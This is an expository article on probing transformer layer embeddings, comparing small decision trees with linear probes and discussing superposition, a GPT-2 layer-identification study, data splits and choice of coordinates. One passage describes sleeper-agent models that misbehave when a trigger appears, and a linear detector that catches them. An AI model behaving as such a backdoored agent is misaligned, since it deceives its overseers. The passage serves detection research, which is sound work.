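# Reading transformer layer embeddings with decision trees and other interpretable classifiers, compared with linear probes

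## Layer embeddings, linear probes and decision trees

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It processes text in small pieces called tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers that changes from layer to layer. Nobody can tell by looking at a vector whether its token comes from a French sentence or a line of Python, so researchers train a much smaller classifier, called a probe, on the vectors to find out. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A decision tree can classify the same vectors with a short sequence of yes/no tests, each on a single number. Few researchers have fitted one small tree and one linear probe to the same vectors and compared the two.

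### From token to layer embedding

The model begins by replacing each token with a starting vector, h₀, from a table that it learned in training. Every layer then contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token alone. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out:

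h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. The formulas omit a step that rescales the vector before each block. The vector after layer 20 therefore equals h₀ plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty feed-forward blocks. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is the layer embedding. Other authors call the layer embedding a "hidden state" or "activation vector".

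To study a property of a whole passage, such as its language, researchers often average the passage's token vectors. This loses detail. For example, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the average cannot separate a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

Inside the feed-forward block there are numbers of another kind. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function φ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix:

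MLP(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The outputs of φ are the neurons' activations, and a layer usually has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, a column of W₂, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a push in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on context.

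Whether a tree's inputs are neurons or residual dimensions matters a great deal. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting every connected matrix to match leaves the model's computation unchanged, so nothing in the architecture makes dimension 12, for example, a natural unit. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because φ acts on each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis, and they expect single neurons to carry independent meaning more often than single residual dimensions do. A linear probe can express the same functions after a rotation because its weights can rotate with the axes, but a tree that tests one axis at a time may perform much worse.

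### The linear probe

For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the property is present. Ordinary logistic regression fits w and b to labelled examples while the language model stays frozen.

This form of the probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used the version for many classes, with softmax in place of the sigmoid. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that others had trained classifiers on word embeddings a year earlier. Alain and Bengio worked on image models. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of held-out images. A probe after the last block misclassified 31%, and the error fell almost continuously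 between the two.

No layer can add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, but deeper layers can arrange that information so that it is easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a dump of the bytes in the image file. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture. A linear probe measures how far a layer has arranged the information for a simple classifier to read. A powerful enough classifier could find the lion even in the bytes, so its success would reveal very little about the layer.

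A high score shows that a linear rule can recover the property from that layer, on data like the test data, but not that the model uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed linearly decodable properties from a language model's representations and found that some properties with high probe scores mattered little to the model's predictions. A high score also does not show that training put the property there. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training, its random layers already reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. Probing studies therefore need control experiments. Several other interpretability methods also yield plausible explanations of random networks, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

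A low linear probe score is also weak evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. A nonlinear classifier might still decode it.

### The decision tree

A decision tree sends each example down a branching path of yes/no questions and gives the answer stored at the end, the leaf. A fitting algorithm picks the questions and thresholds from labelled data. Here is an invented tree with three leaves, for detecting French text from two coordinates of an embedding:

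- Is coordinate 12 above 0.4? If not, the answer is "not French".
- If it is, is coordinate 7 above 1.1? If so, the answer is "not French"; otherwise it is "French".

A linear probe on the same coordinates, also invented, could be p = sigmoid(2x₁₂ − x₇ − 0.5), where p is the probability that the token is French. For a token with x₁₂ = 0.9 and x₇ = 0.2, the tree outputs "French" and the probe gives a probability of 0.75. The two disagree when x₁₂ = 1.6 and x₇ = 2.0. The probe still gives a probability of 0.67 because the high x₁₂ offsets the high x₇, but the tree outputs "not French" because it has no such offset.

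The tree divides the plane into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, or into boxes when there are more coordinates. The linear probe divides it with one straight line, or with one flat boundary in higher dimensions. No choice of weights can make the probe match this tree, which labels the points (0, 0) and (2, 2) "not French" but their midpoint, (1, 1), "French". A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both ends fall below the threshold, the midpoint does too.

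Decision trees, by contrast, represent slanted boundaries poorly. A linear probe needs only two weights to represent a boundary such as "coordinate 12 exceeds coordinate 7", while a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many small steps. If a model spreads a property thinly over hundreds of coordinates, the boundary slants in hundreds of dimensions, and a small tree is very unlikely to approximate it well.

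A fair comparison of trees and linear probes needs a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The usual measure is AUC (also AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a classifier for detecting French gives two French texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three English texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The French text scores higher in five of the six French–English pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A tree with three leaves can produce at most three different scores, and the resulting ties can lower its AUC below that of a linear probe that is no more accurate.

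### Directions and superposition

Researchers use linear probes partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in embedding space. Under this hypothesis, an embedding is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. If the hypothesis is right, a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates is enough to measure a concept.

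*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has a lot of support, but Lee and colleagues criticize it as so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

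A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the label is defined. Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like a non-linear representation. But linear probes reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone", as seen by the player to move. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player is playing, and no weighted sum of these two facts gives the colour. A decision tree with both facts as coordinates could recover colour with three splits, and its written rules would show how the two facts determine it.

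Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers represent concepts linearly, despite their many non-linear steps, because of their architecture. The final output layer and the part of attention that carries content between tokens are both linear maps, so whatever passes through them has to lie along fixed directions. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a non-linear output stage. That stage reached about 95% accuracy, against about 20% for a linear probe on the same hidden states. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. The experiment is good evidence that linear structure is optional where no later step requires it. The accompanying theorem is less surprising because it covers only features that some linear map can already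 decode.

A second idea complicates the reading of any single coordinate. Superposition is the storage of more features than the embedding has dimensions. At most d directions can stand at right angles in d dimensions, but vastly more can be nearly at right angles, and a model can use them all if only a few features are active at a time. The price is interference. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the directions of the features and z₁, z₂ and so on their strengths, the score of a linear probe is

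w·h = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + …

and every feature whose direction is not exactly at right angles to w leaks into the total.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many dimensions are needed to recover the strengths of linearly stored features. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. A suitable non-linear method can recover all the strengths from about k·log(m/k) dimensions, whereas linear probes need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Doubling k thus roughly doubles the first requirement and roughly quadruples the second. A model can therefore store features linearly that no linear probe reads accurately. The theorem doesn't show that decision trees can read them, because its non-linear method solves an optimisation problem over all the features together, while a tree applies only a handful of yes/no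 tests.

Their analysis also implies that a probe's weights can misrepresent how a feature is stored, because a good w has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions but need not point along its own feature's direction.

For years superposition was also the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons, which fire for several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found many of them in the early layers of the Pythia language models, and in the middle layers found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, such as text being Python code. Critics challenged the superposition explanation in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was wrong in the best-known examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated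 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports a less encouraging result, that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. If the critics are right, a decision tree's splits should be much easier to put into words when they use neurons than when they use residual dimensions, but this has not yet been measured.

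### Two reasons to probe

People train probes for two quite different reasons, and a good probe for one can be a poor probe for the other.

Some people only want a detector that works, and for them any classifier will do, readable or not, so long as it holds up on new data. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for it from pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector's direction is the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Such a detector can be used without knowing how the model represents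 what it is about to do.

Others want to learn how the model stores something. A powerful probe is a problem for them because it may compute the answer itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that a probe should measure how easy the property is to decode, whereas an ordinary classifier aims at performance. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes, arguing that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. They are right about the quantity of information, but we can infer little about its form from its quantity.

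A small decision tree is non-linear, so it can combine features that the model represents separately, as in the Othello case. It is also only a few lines long, so a person can check it. A linear probe has a simple form but may have four thousand weights to interpret. When does a person learn more from a tree's splits than from a linear probe's weights?

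## Starting with a linear baseline: which layer did a vector come from?

A decision tree's score means little without a linear probe's score on the same vectors, so the linear probe comes first. A good practice task is predicting which layer of a model a vector came from. The labels require no annotation and contain no errors, since whoever extracted the vector knows its layer.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution and Migration of Different Layer Embedding in LLMs*, trained a linear classifier to predict which layer a vector came from. They had doubts about the logit lens, a popular technique that multiplies a middle-layer embedding by the matrix the model uses to turn its last-layer embedding into a next-token prediction. If middle layers arrange their vectors differently from the last layer, the output of the lens may be meaningless.

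### The experiment

Huang and colleagues took film reviews from the IMDB dataset, cut each to a fixed number of tokens, ran them through the GPT-2 family of models and kept every token's vector at every layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Counting the starting vector h₀ as a layer gives 13 classes. The classifier computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

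The classifier named the right layer for up to 92% of the vectors from the smallest model, where guessing would get 1 in 13 right (about 8%). For GPT-2 XL, the largest, it reached about 60%, but with 49 classes, guessing would get only 2% right. The classifier therefore did about 12 times as well as guessing on the small model and about 29 times as well on the large one, although Huang and colleagues describe its performance as worse on larger models. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that vectors from neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models, which also makes those layers harder to tell apart.

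Accuracy rose with the number of reviews and the number of tokens taken from each. Huang and colleagues found the effect of token count strange, since the training and test excerpts had the same length. A simple explanation is that longer excerpts supply more training vectors. They later ran experiments on 5,000 texts from the Pile, a more varied collection, and considered the results confirmed.

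### What the classifier used

For their follow-up tests, Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, giving 25 classes, with 1,000 reviews cut to 30 tokens each.

| Test on GPT-2 medium | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, nothing changed | 83.22% |
| Four most used dimensions masked | 83.03% |
| News articles, same classifier | 66% |
| All vectors scaled to the same length, classifier retrained | 64% |
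| Guessing | 4% |

The drop on news articles means that some of what the classifier learned was specific to film reviews. Huang and colleagues suspected that punctuation was responsible but did not test this. Much of what the classifier learned still carried over, since 66% accuracy is about sixteen times the guessing rate.

A vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, usually grows with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. Length is a crude clue to a vector's layer and doesn't show how that layer represents language. Without it, the classifier lost 19 points.

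A linear classifier can't compute a length, because squaring is not a weighted sum, but it can come close. Suppose that the vectors of all layers lean in a common direction, and let t be how far a vector extends that way. Longer vectors then have a larger t. Three layers could have these scores:

- layer 1: 0
- layer 2: t − 1
- layer 3: 2t − 3

Layer 1 has the highest score when t is below 1, layer 2 when t is between 1 and 2, and layer 3 when t is above 2. The classifier thus sorts vectors by t, using weights that rise from layer to layer. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the largest contributions were mostly negative for early layers and mostly positive for late ones, though this pattern could have other explanations.

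They also gave the classifier random vectors that matched each layer's length statistics, and it failed on them. This doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on length. A random vector has only a small component in any one direction compared with its length, so a classifier that tracked length through t would fail on it too. Training a classifier on length alone would be a more direct test, but they don't report doing this.

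The evidence also seems to be spread widely across the dimensions. No dimension contributed more than about 1% to the prediction of any layer. Dimensions 591, 690, 581 and 239 repeatedly ranked near the top across runs, yet masking all four reduced performance by only 0.19 points.

These percentages come from the sizes of the weights, which can mislead. If one dimension's values are ten times as large as another's, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Residual streams contain such dimensions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) mentions a few "rogue" dimensions that account for most of the total variance. Huang and colleagues do not mention putting the dimensions on a common scale before the main experiment, so a rogue dimension could matter far more than its weight suggests. For anyone who wants to fit a tree, a better test than comparing weights is to fit a classifier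 to each dimension separately and see how well the best one does.

### Do the layers occupy different subspaces?

Huang and colleagues' results do not prove that embeddings of different layers belong to different subspaces, although they concluded that they had "basically proved" it. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space.

If a linear classifier does better than a constant guess, the classes must have different average vectors. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if these averages differ, for logistic loss and every other convex loss. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if each vector were replaced by the average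 of its class. If the averages are all equal, the classifier would then receive the same input for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess.

So the 92% shows that the layers have different averages. Two clouds of points that span the same plane occupy the same subspace, but a straight line easily separates them if one lies to the left of the other. Such a shift is hard to avoid in a transformer because each feed-forward block adds a constant vector, b₂, to every token.

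The inference also fails in the other direction, because a linear probe can fail even when the subspaces are very different. Suppose that layer A's vectors all lie on the horizontal axis, evenly on both sides of zero, and layer B's lie on the vertical axis in the same way. Both averages are zero, so a logistic probe fitted to its optimum has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its fitting data. Other linear scores may still rank the classes better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. A decision tree needs only two splits to label a vector as layer A if its horizontal coordinate is above 0.1 or below −0.1, and it errs only on vectors of A very close to zero. A tree is the better test for this kind of difference, as long as the subspaces line up with the axes.

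Measuring the directions themselves gives more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports the angles between the subspaces that frequently active latents span at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. The early, middle and late layers form separate clusters. Similarly, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained at one late layer works well at other late layers but poorly at early ones.

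A concept's direction also changes over fairly short stretches of a network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the direction at the start and end of the layers in which the model forms the concept. Across 493 concept-model pairs, the average cosine was 0.285, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle.

By contrast, Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the vectors of all layers, and it reconstructed them about as well as separate SAEs do, which suggests that the layers overlap a good deal. But for any one token, many latents were active at only one layer, so the dictionary may be partly split by layer. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues make, namely that neighbouring layers share many of their directions, while early and late layers share far fewer.

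### Why to split by text

Huang and colleagues do not state whether they split their data into training and test sets by review or by token, which can change the score a lot.

Vectors from the same review resemble each other because their tokens share a topic and a writer, and because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If some of these vectors are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier can get a higher test score by learning quirks of that review that will not help on any other.

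A careless split can also lower the score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split often put one half of a pair in the training set and the other half in the test set, where it looked like a training example with the wrong label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, well below chance, but rose to 56% when Yen kept the pairs together. Layer identification has the same problem, because a token's vectors at layers 7 and 8 are nearly identical but have different labels. A split by token could raise or lower the 92%.

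The remedy is to assign whole texts to training or test before cutting them up, as *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship, does. Sometimes the natural unit is a question rather than a document. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits by question so that no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning it was trained on. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) rules out random splits of single rows and treats a near-perfect AUC as a warning sign. One such AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting.

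Even with a split by text, a layer classifier can memorise some of the vectors it will be tested on. GPT-2's starting vector, h₀, depends only on the token and its position, so the word "the" in fifth place has exactly the same h₀ in every review. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter split that would prevent this, in which no word from the training data appears in the test data in any form.

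The number of texts also limits how precise the score is. A thousand reviews of 30 tokens each yield 750,000 vectors across GPT-2 medium's 25 classes, but vectors from the same review are not independent. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole texts, because resampling individual vectors usually makes them far too narrow.

### What a tree would probably do

The first next step Huang and colleagues listed was to classify the embeddings with other interpretable models, such as a decision tree. Nobody appears to have published that experiment since. The closest experiment is in *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, a forum post that compressed the residual stream at each layer into one code from a fixed set and fitted a decision tree to the sequence of codes. That tree was trained to recognise a type of prompt using codes from all the layers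 at once, so we can still only predict how a tree would do on the layer task.

A decision tree with three levels of questions would be limited by its size alone, because it has at most eight leaves and each leaf predicts one layer. With 13 equally common classes, its accuracy can't exceed 8/13, about 62%, even if it makes no mistakes on the eight layers it can predict. A tree needs at least five levels to cover the 25 classes of GPT-2 medium. A two-class task, such as predicting whether a vector comes from the first half of the network, would allow a fairer comparison with the linear probe.

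Vector length should provide the most useful splits if we add it to the data as an extra coordinate. In GPT-2 small, length grows by about 11% per layer, according to measurements in *Intrinsic Structure*. If lengths within one layer typically vary by 10% around their average, the best threshold would tell two neighbouring layers apart only about 70% of the time, but would almost always tell the first layer from the last. A few splits on length should sort the vectors roughly by depth, and further splits on length would add little.

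The last layer may be easy to identify because of how software exports its vectors. Yen found that a widely used library returned the last layer's vectors after the model's final rescaling step, but all the others without that step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average vector length dropped from 393 to 273 at that point. Huang and colleagues saw the opposite in GPT-2, where the last layer's vectors were much longer than the rest, possibly for the same reason. A tree could use this export difference to isolate the last layer with one split.

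When all vectors have the same length, a tree should do much worse than the linear classifier's 64%, because the remaining evidence seems to be spread over hundreds of dimensions. Rogue dimensions are the most likely exception. If a small tree did come close to 64%, it would show that a few dimensions are enough to identify the layer, which was not apparent from the linear weights.

### What to record before trying a tree

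These results from the linear probe make a later tree much easier to interpret:

- The number of classes, the guessing rate and the exact source of the vectors, including whether they are single tokens or averages and whether the last layer comes before or after the final rescaling.
- The number of separate texts in the training and test sets, and how much the score varies when the test texts are resampled.
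- The score on the training data, the score on the test data, and which classes the probe confuses. An accuracy of 60% with every error one layer off is a very different result from 60% with errors all over the network.
- The score from vector length alone, and the score after scaling all vectors to the same length.
- The score on texts from another source, without retraining.
- The score after training on shuffled labels.
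- The score from the best single coordinate, the best five and the best twenty, chosen on the training data, with a new probe each time. If five coordinates come close to the full score, a small tree has a good chance. If the score is still climbing at several hundred, the tree will probably lose.

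## Choosing the coordinates a tree will split on

A small tree does badly when the evidence for a label is spread over hundreds of coordinates. How widely it is spread depends on the choice of axes, which a researcher can change before fitting a classifier, for example by rewriting the embedding as principal components or SAE latents. The change often has little effect on a linear probe, but it can improve a tree's performance from chance to a perfect score.

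### Rotation

To rotate a set of vectors, multiply each of them by the same orthogonal matrix R, which preserves all lengths and angles. The usual linear probe is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. After a rotation R, the weights Rw give each rotated vector the same score that w gave the original, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Rw also has the same length as w, so the penalty stays the same. The best probe on the rotated vectors therefore makes the same predictions as the best probe on the originals. This no longer holds exactly if the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights (L1), or if each coordinate is rescaled to the same variance before fitting.

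By contrast, rescaling a coordinate has no real effect on a tree, because a split such as "coordinate 12 above 0.4" depends only on the order of the values, and the threshold can move with the scale. But rotating the embedding space turns each coordinate into a mixture of the old ones, which gives the tree a different set of splits to choose from.

As an example of how much this can matter, suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and is labeled positive if they sum to more than zero. A linear probe with equal positive weights classifies every vector correctly.

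Now suppose a tree tests at most k different coordinates on the way to any leaf. Even with their exact values, the best possible guess is the sign of their sum. This partial sum has a correlation of ρ = √(k/768) with the full sum, and two normal variables with correlation ρ and mean zero have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. So the tree's accuracy can't exceed

1/2 + arcsin(√(k/768))/π

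| Coordinates tested on a path (k) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% |
| 10 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 61.8% |
| 384 | 75.0% |
| 695 | 90.0% |

Real trees do worse, because a split tests only whether a value is above a threshold. A tree that checks whether each of ten coordinates is above zero needs 1,024 leaves and gets about 52.8% right.

If we next rotate the vectors so that the first axis points along (1, 1, …, 1), the new first coordinate is the old total divided by √768, and a single split at zero classifies every vector correctly. The rotated vectors still have 768 independent normal coordinates, with the same distribution as before, so we would need the labels to tell that this rotation is better than any other.

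An L2-regularized linear probe is rotationally invariant, and Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that any such learning procedure needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features. If only one of 768 coordinates matters, a tree searches 768 axes, while the probe has to find the right direction among all possible ones.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that random forests and boosted trees beat neural networks on ordinary tables, with columns such as age and weight. When they rotated the tables at random, the neural networks did better. Rotation did less harm when they first removed the less important half of the columns. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduces a transformer for small tables, also reports that LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, lost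 most of its accuracy under rotation, while an ordinary neural network was unaffected.

These experiments used ensembles and tables, so they don't show how a single tree would do on embeddings. They do show what has to be true for it to do well, which is that the axes resemble a table's columns more than a random rotation of them. Oblique splits, which test weighted sums, are another way round the problem. A researcher who wants to keep axis-aligned splits has five main kinds of coordinates to choose from:

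| Coordinates | Example of a split | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Residual dimensions | Dimension 12 is above 0.4 | Nothing extra |
| Neurons | Neuron 2760 is strongly negative | Recording activations inside the feed-forward block |
| Principal components | The vector lies far along the third main direction of variation | Unlabelled vectors |
| SAE latents | Latent 512 is active | A trained SAE |
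| Concept scores | The probe for French gives a positive score | Labelled examples of each concept |

### Raw residual dimensions

Training might align features with the dimensions of the residual stream, although nothing in the architecture does. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. Rotating the axes would change those updates, so the choice of axes can affect what the model learns.

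Some dimensions, known as rogue dimensions, account for most of an embedding's variance. Their high variance gives them no advantage in a tree, because a split depends only on the order of the values. A rogue dimension is useful only if it separates the classes, and fitting a tree with one split is enough to check this in seconds.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of axes matters inside Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked individual units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top-ranked ones and replaced the rest with average values. They then counted how many units they had to keep for the model to behave normally.

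Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons as when they used the dimensions of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. A block's output is its neuron activations multiplied by a matrix, so both sets of units describe the same contribution to the residual stream along different axes. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because they form a privileged basis.

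With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough, roughly as few as with SAE latents. That is still far more than a small tree can use, and a set of units that controls the model's behaviour is not a classifier. But if the evidence for a grammatical property is this much more concentrated in neurons than in raw residual dimensions, those dimensions are a poor first choice for a tree. They are still a useful baseline, because a tree on any other coordinates ought to beat a tree on these.

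### Neurons

In theory, neurons are the strongest candidates for natural axes, but a split on a neuron is only readable if someone can describe the neuron's activity in words. Opinion on how often this is possible has changed a great deal. In 2023, Anthropic researchers studying a small one-layer model scored its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

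Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models the activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own job. A tree can treat the two signs separately by putting one split at each end of the range. A linear probe has a single weight for the neuron, so if a high value counts towards a class, a low value has to count against it.

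The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on choices such as how weak an activation to count. Setting the threshold of a tree's split involves the same choice. One example from Cammarata is a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A high threshold on this neuron might pick out the *Titanic*, while a low one would pick out something closer to old ships.

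*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also supports high thresholds. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

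A high threshold limits accuracy because few tokens exceed it. A split at the 97th percentile sends only 3% of tokens down one branch. If half of all tokens have the label, this split can't achieve more than 53% accuracy, even if it is right about every token in that branch. When labels apply to whole passages, it helps to use each neuron's highest activation over the passage, because a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred may still fire at least once in most of the relevant passages.

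It's also unclear how far these results carry over to other models. Tigges and colleagues could set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. For the same increase in loss, inneratom-ai found that Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons, depending on size, so moderate activations seem to matter more in those models.

The low rate of mixed neurons that Shone and Dunlap report is only limited evidence for trees, because it describes what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas a split depends on when the neuron fires. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about John the Evangelist. Its output has a single meaning, but a split on it would put cybersecurity and the Bible in the same branch. The split would therefore be bad for predicting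 the topic, though fine for predicting the next word.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. A tree can use labels to choose neurons and can combine several, so it should do better than these detectors. None of these studies compared such a tree with a linear probe.

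### Principal components

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if the model has plenty of room for its features. As the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, features can stand at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. Suppose that a layer has two features, A and B, and two neurons:

neuron 1 = (A + B)/√2

neuron 2 = (A − B)/√2

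Both neurons look mixed, but turning the axes by 45 degrees separates A and B perfectly. Here the only problem is the rotation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose a rotation without labels. Its first axis is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. This works well if differences between the classes cause much of the variation. Suppose that two equally common classes have averages 2 apart in some direction, and that within each class the vectors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The total variance is then 2 in the direction that separates the classes and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so with enough data PCA's first axis lies close to the separating direction. One split on that axis classifies about 84%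 of the vectors correctly, which matches the best linear probe. If the separating direction is spread evenly over 768 raw coordinates, a split on one of them classifies only 51.4% correctly.

PCA doesn't help in the earlier example with the sum of 768 coordinates, because the vectors vary equally in every direction. In real embeddings, rogue dimensions can dominate the first few components unless someone rescales the dimensions first.

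*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components were more readable than neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and gave a more complete account of its embeddings. This evidence comes from one old image model, though, and a language model's largest component may mean very little. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined an SAE latent whose direction nearly matched the first principal component. The latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no discernible token-level meaning.

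A component's meaning also depends on the texts used to compute it. The third component computed from film reviews may be unrelated to the third component computed from news articles, so a tree that splits on it is hard to reuse or compare with other people's trees.

### SAE latents

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes an example in which an SAE turns 768 numbers into 6,144 latents, with exactly 8 active on each token. This suits a tree because zero is a natural threshold. If latent 512 is above zero, for example, its feature is present.

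Some latents are much harder to describe than others, and a tree could easily split on one with no obvious name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted a latent as semantic if its weights linked it to a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met this test. The exact share depends on their cut-offs, and a latent that fails may still do something specific, such as directing attention in the next layer. When five doctoral students tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool for exploring latents, some of them found latents they couldn't interpret.

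Even a latent with a clear meaning may fire weakly on unrelated inputs. Cao and colleagues describe one that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly to "Republican" and "Democrat". Splitting on this latent at a threshold of zero would put political words in the branch for time.

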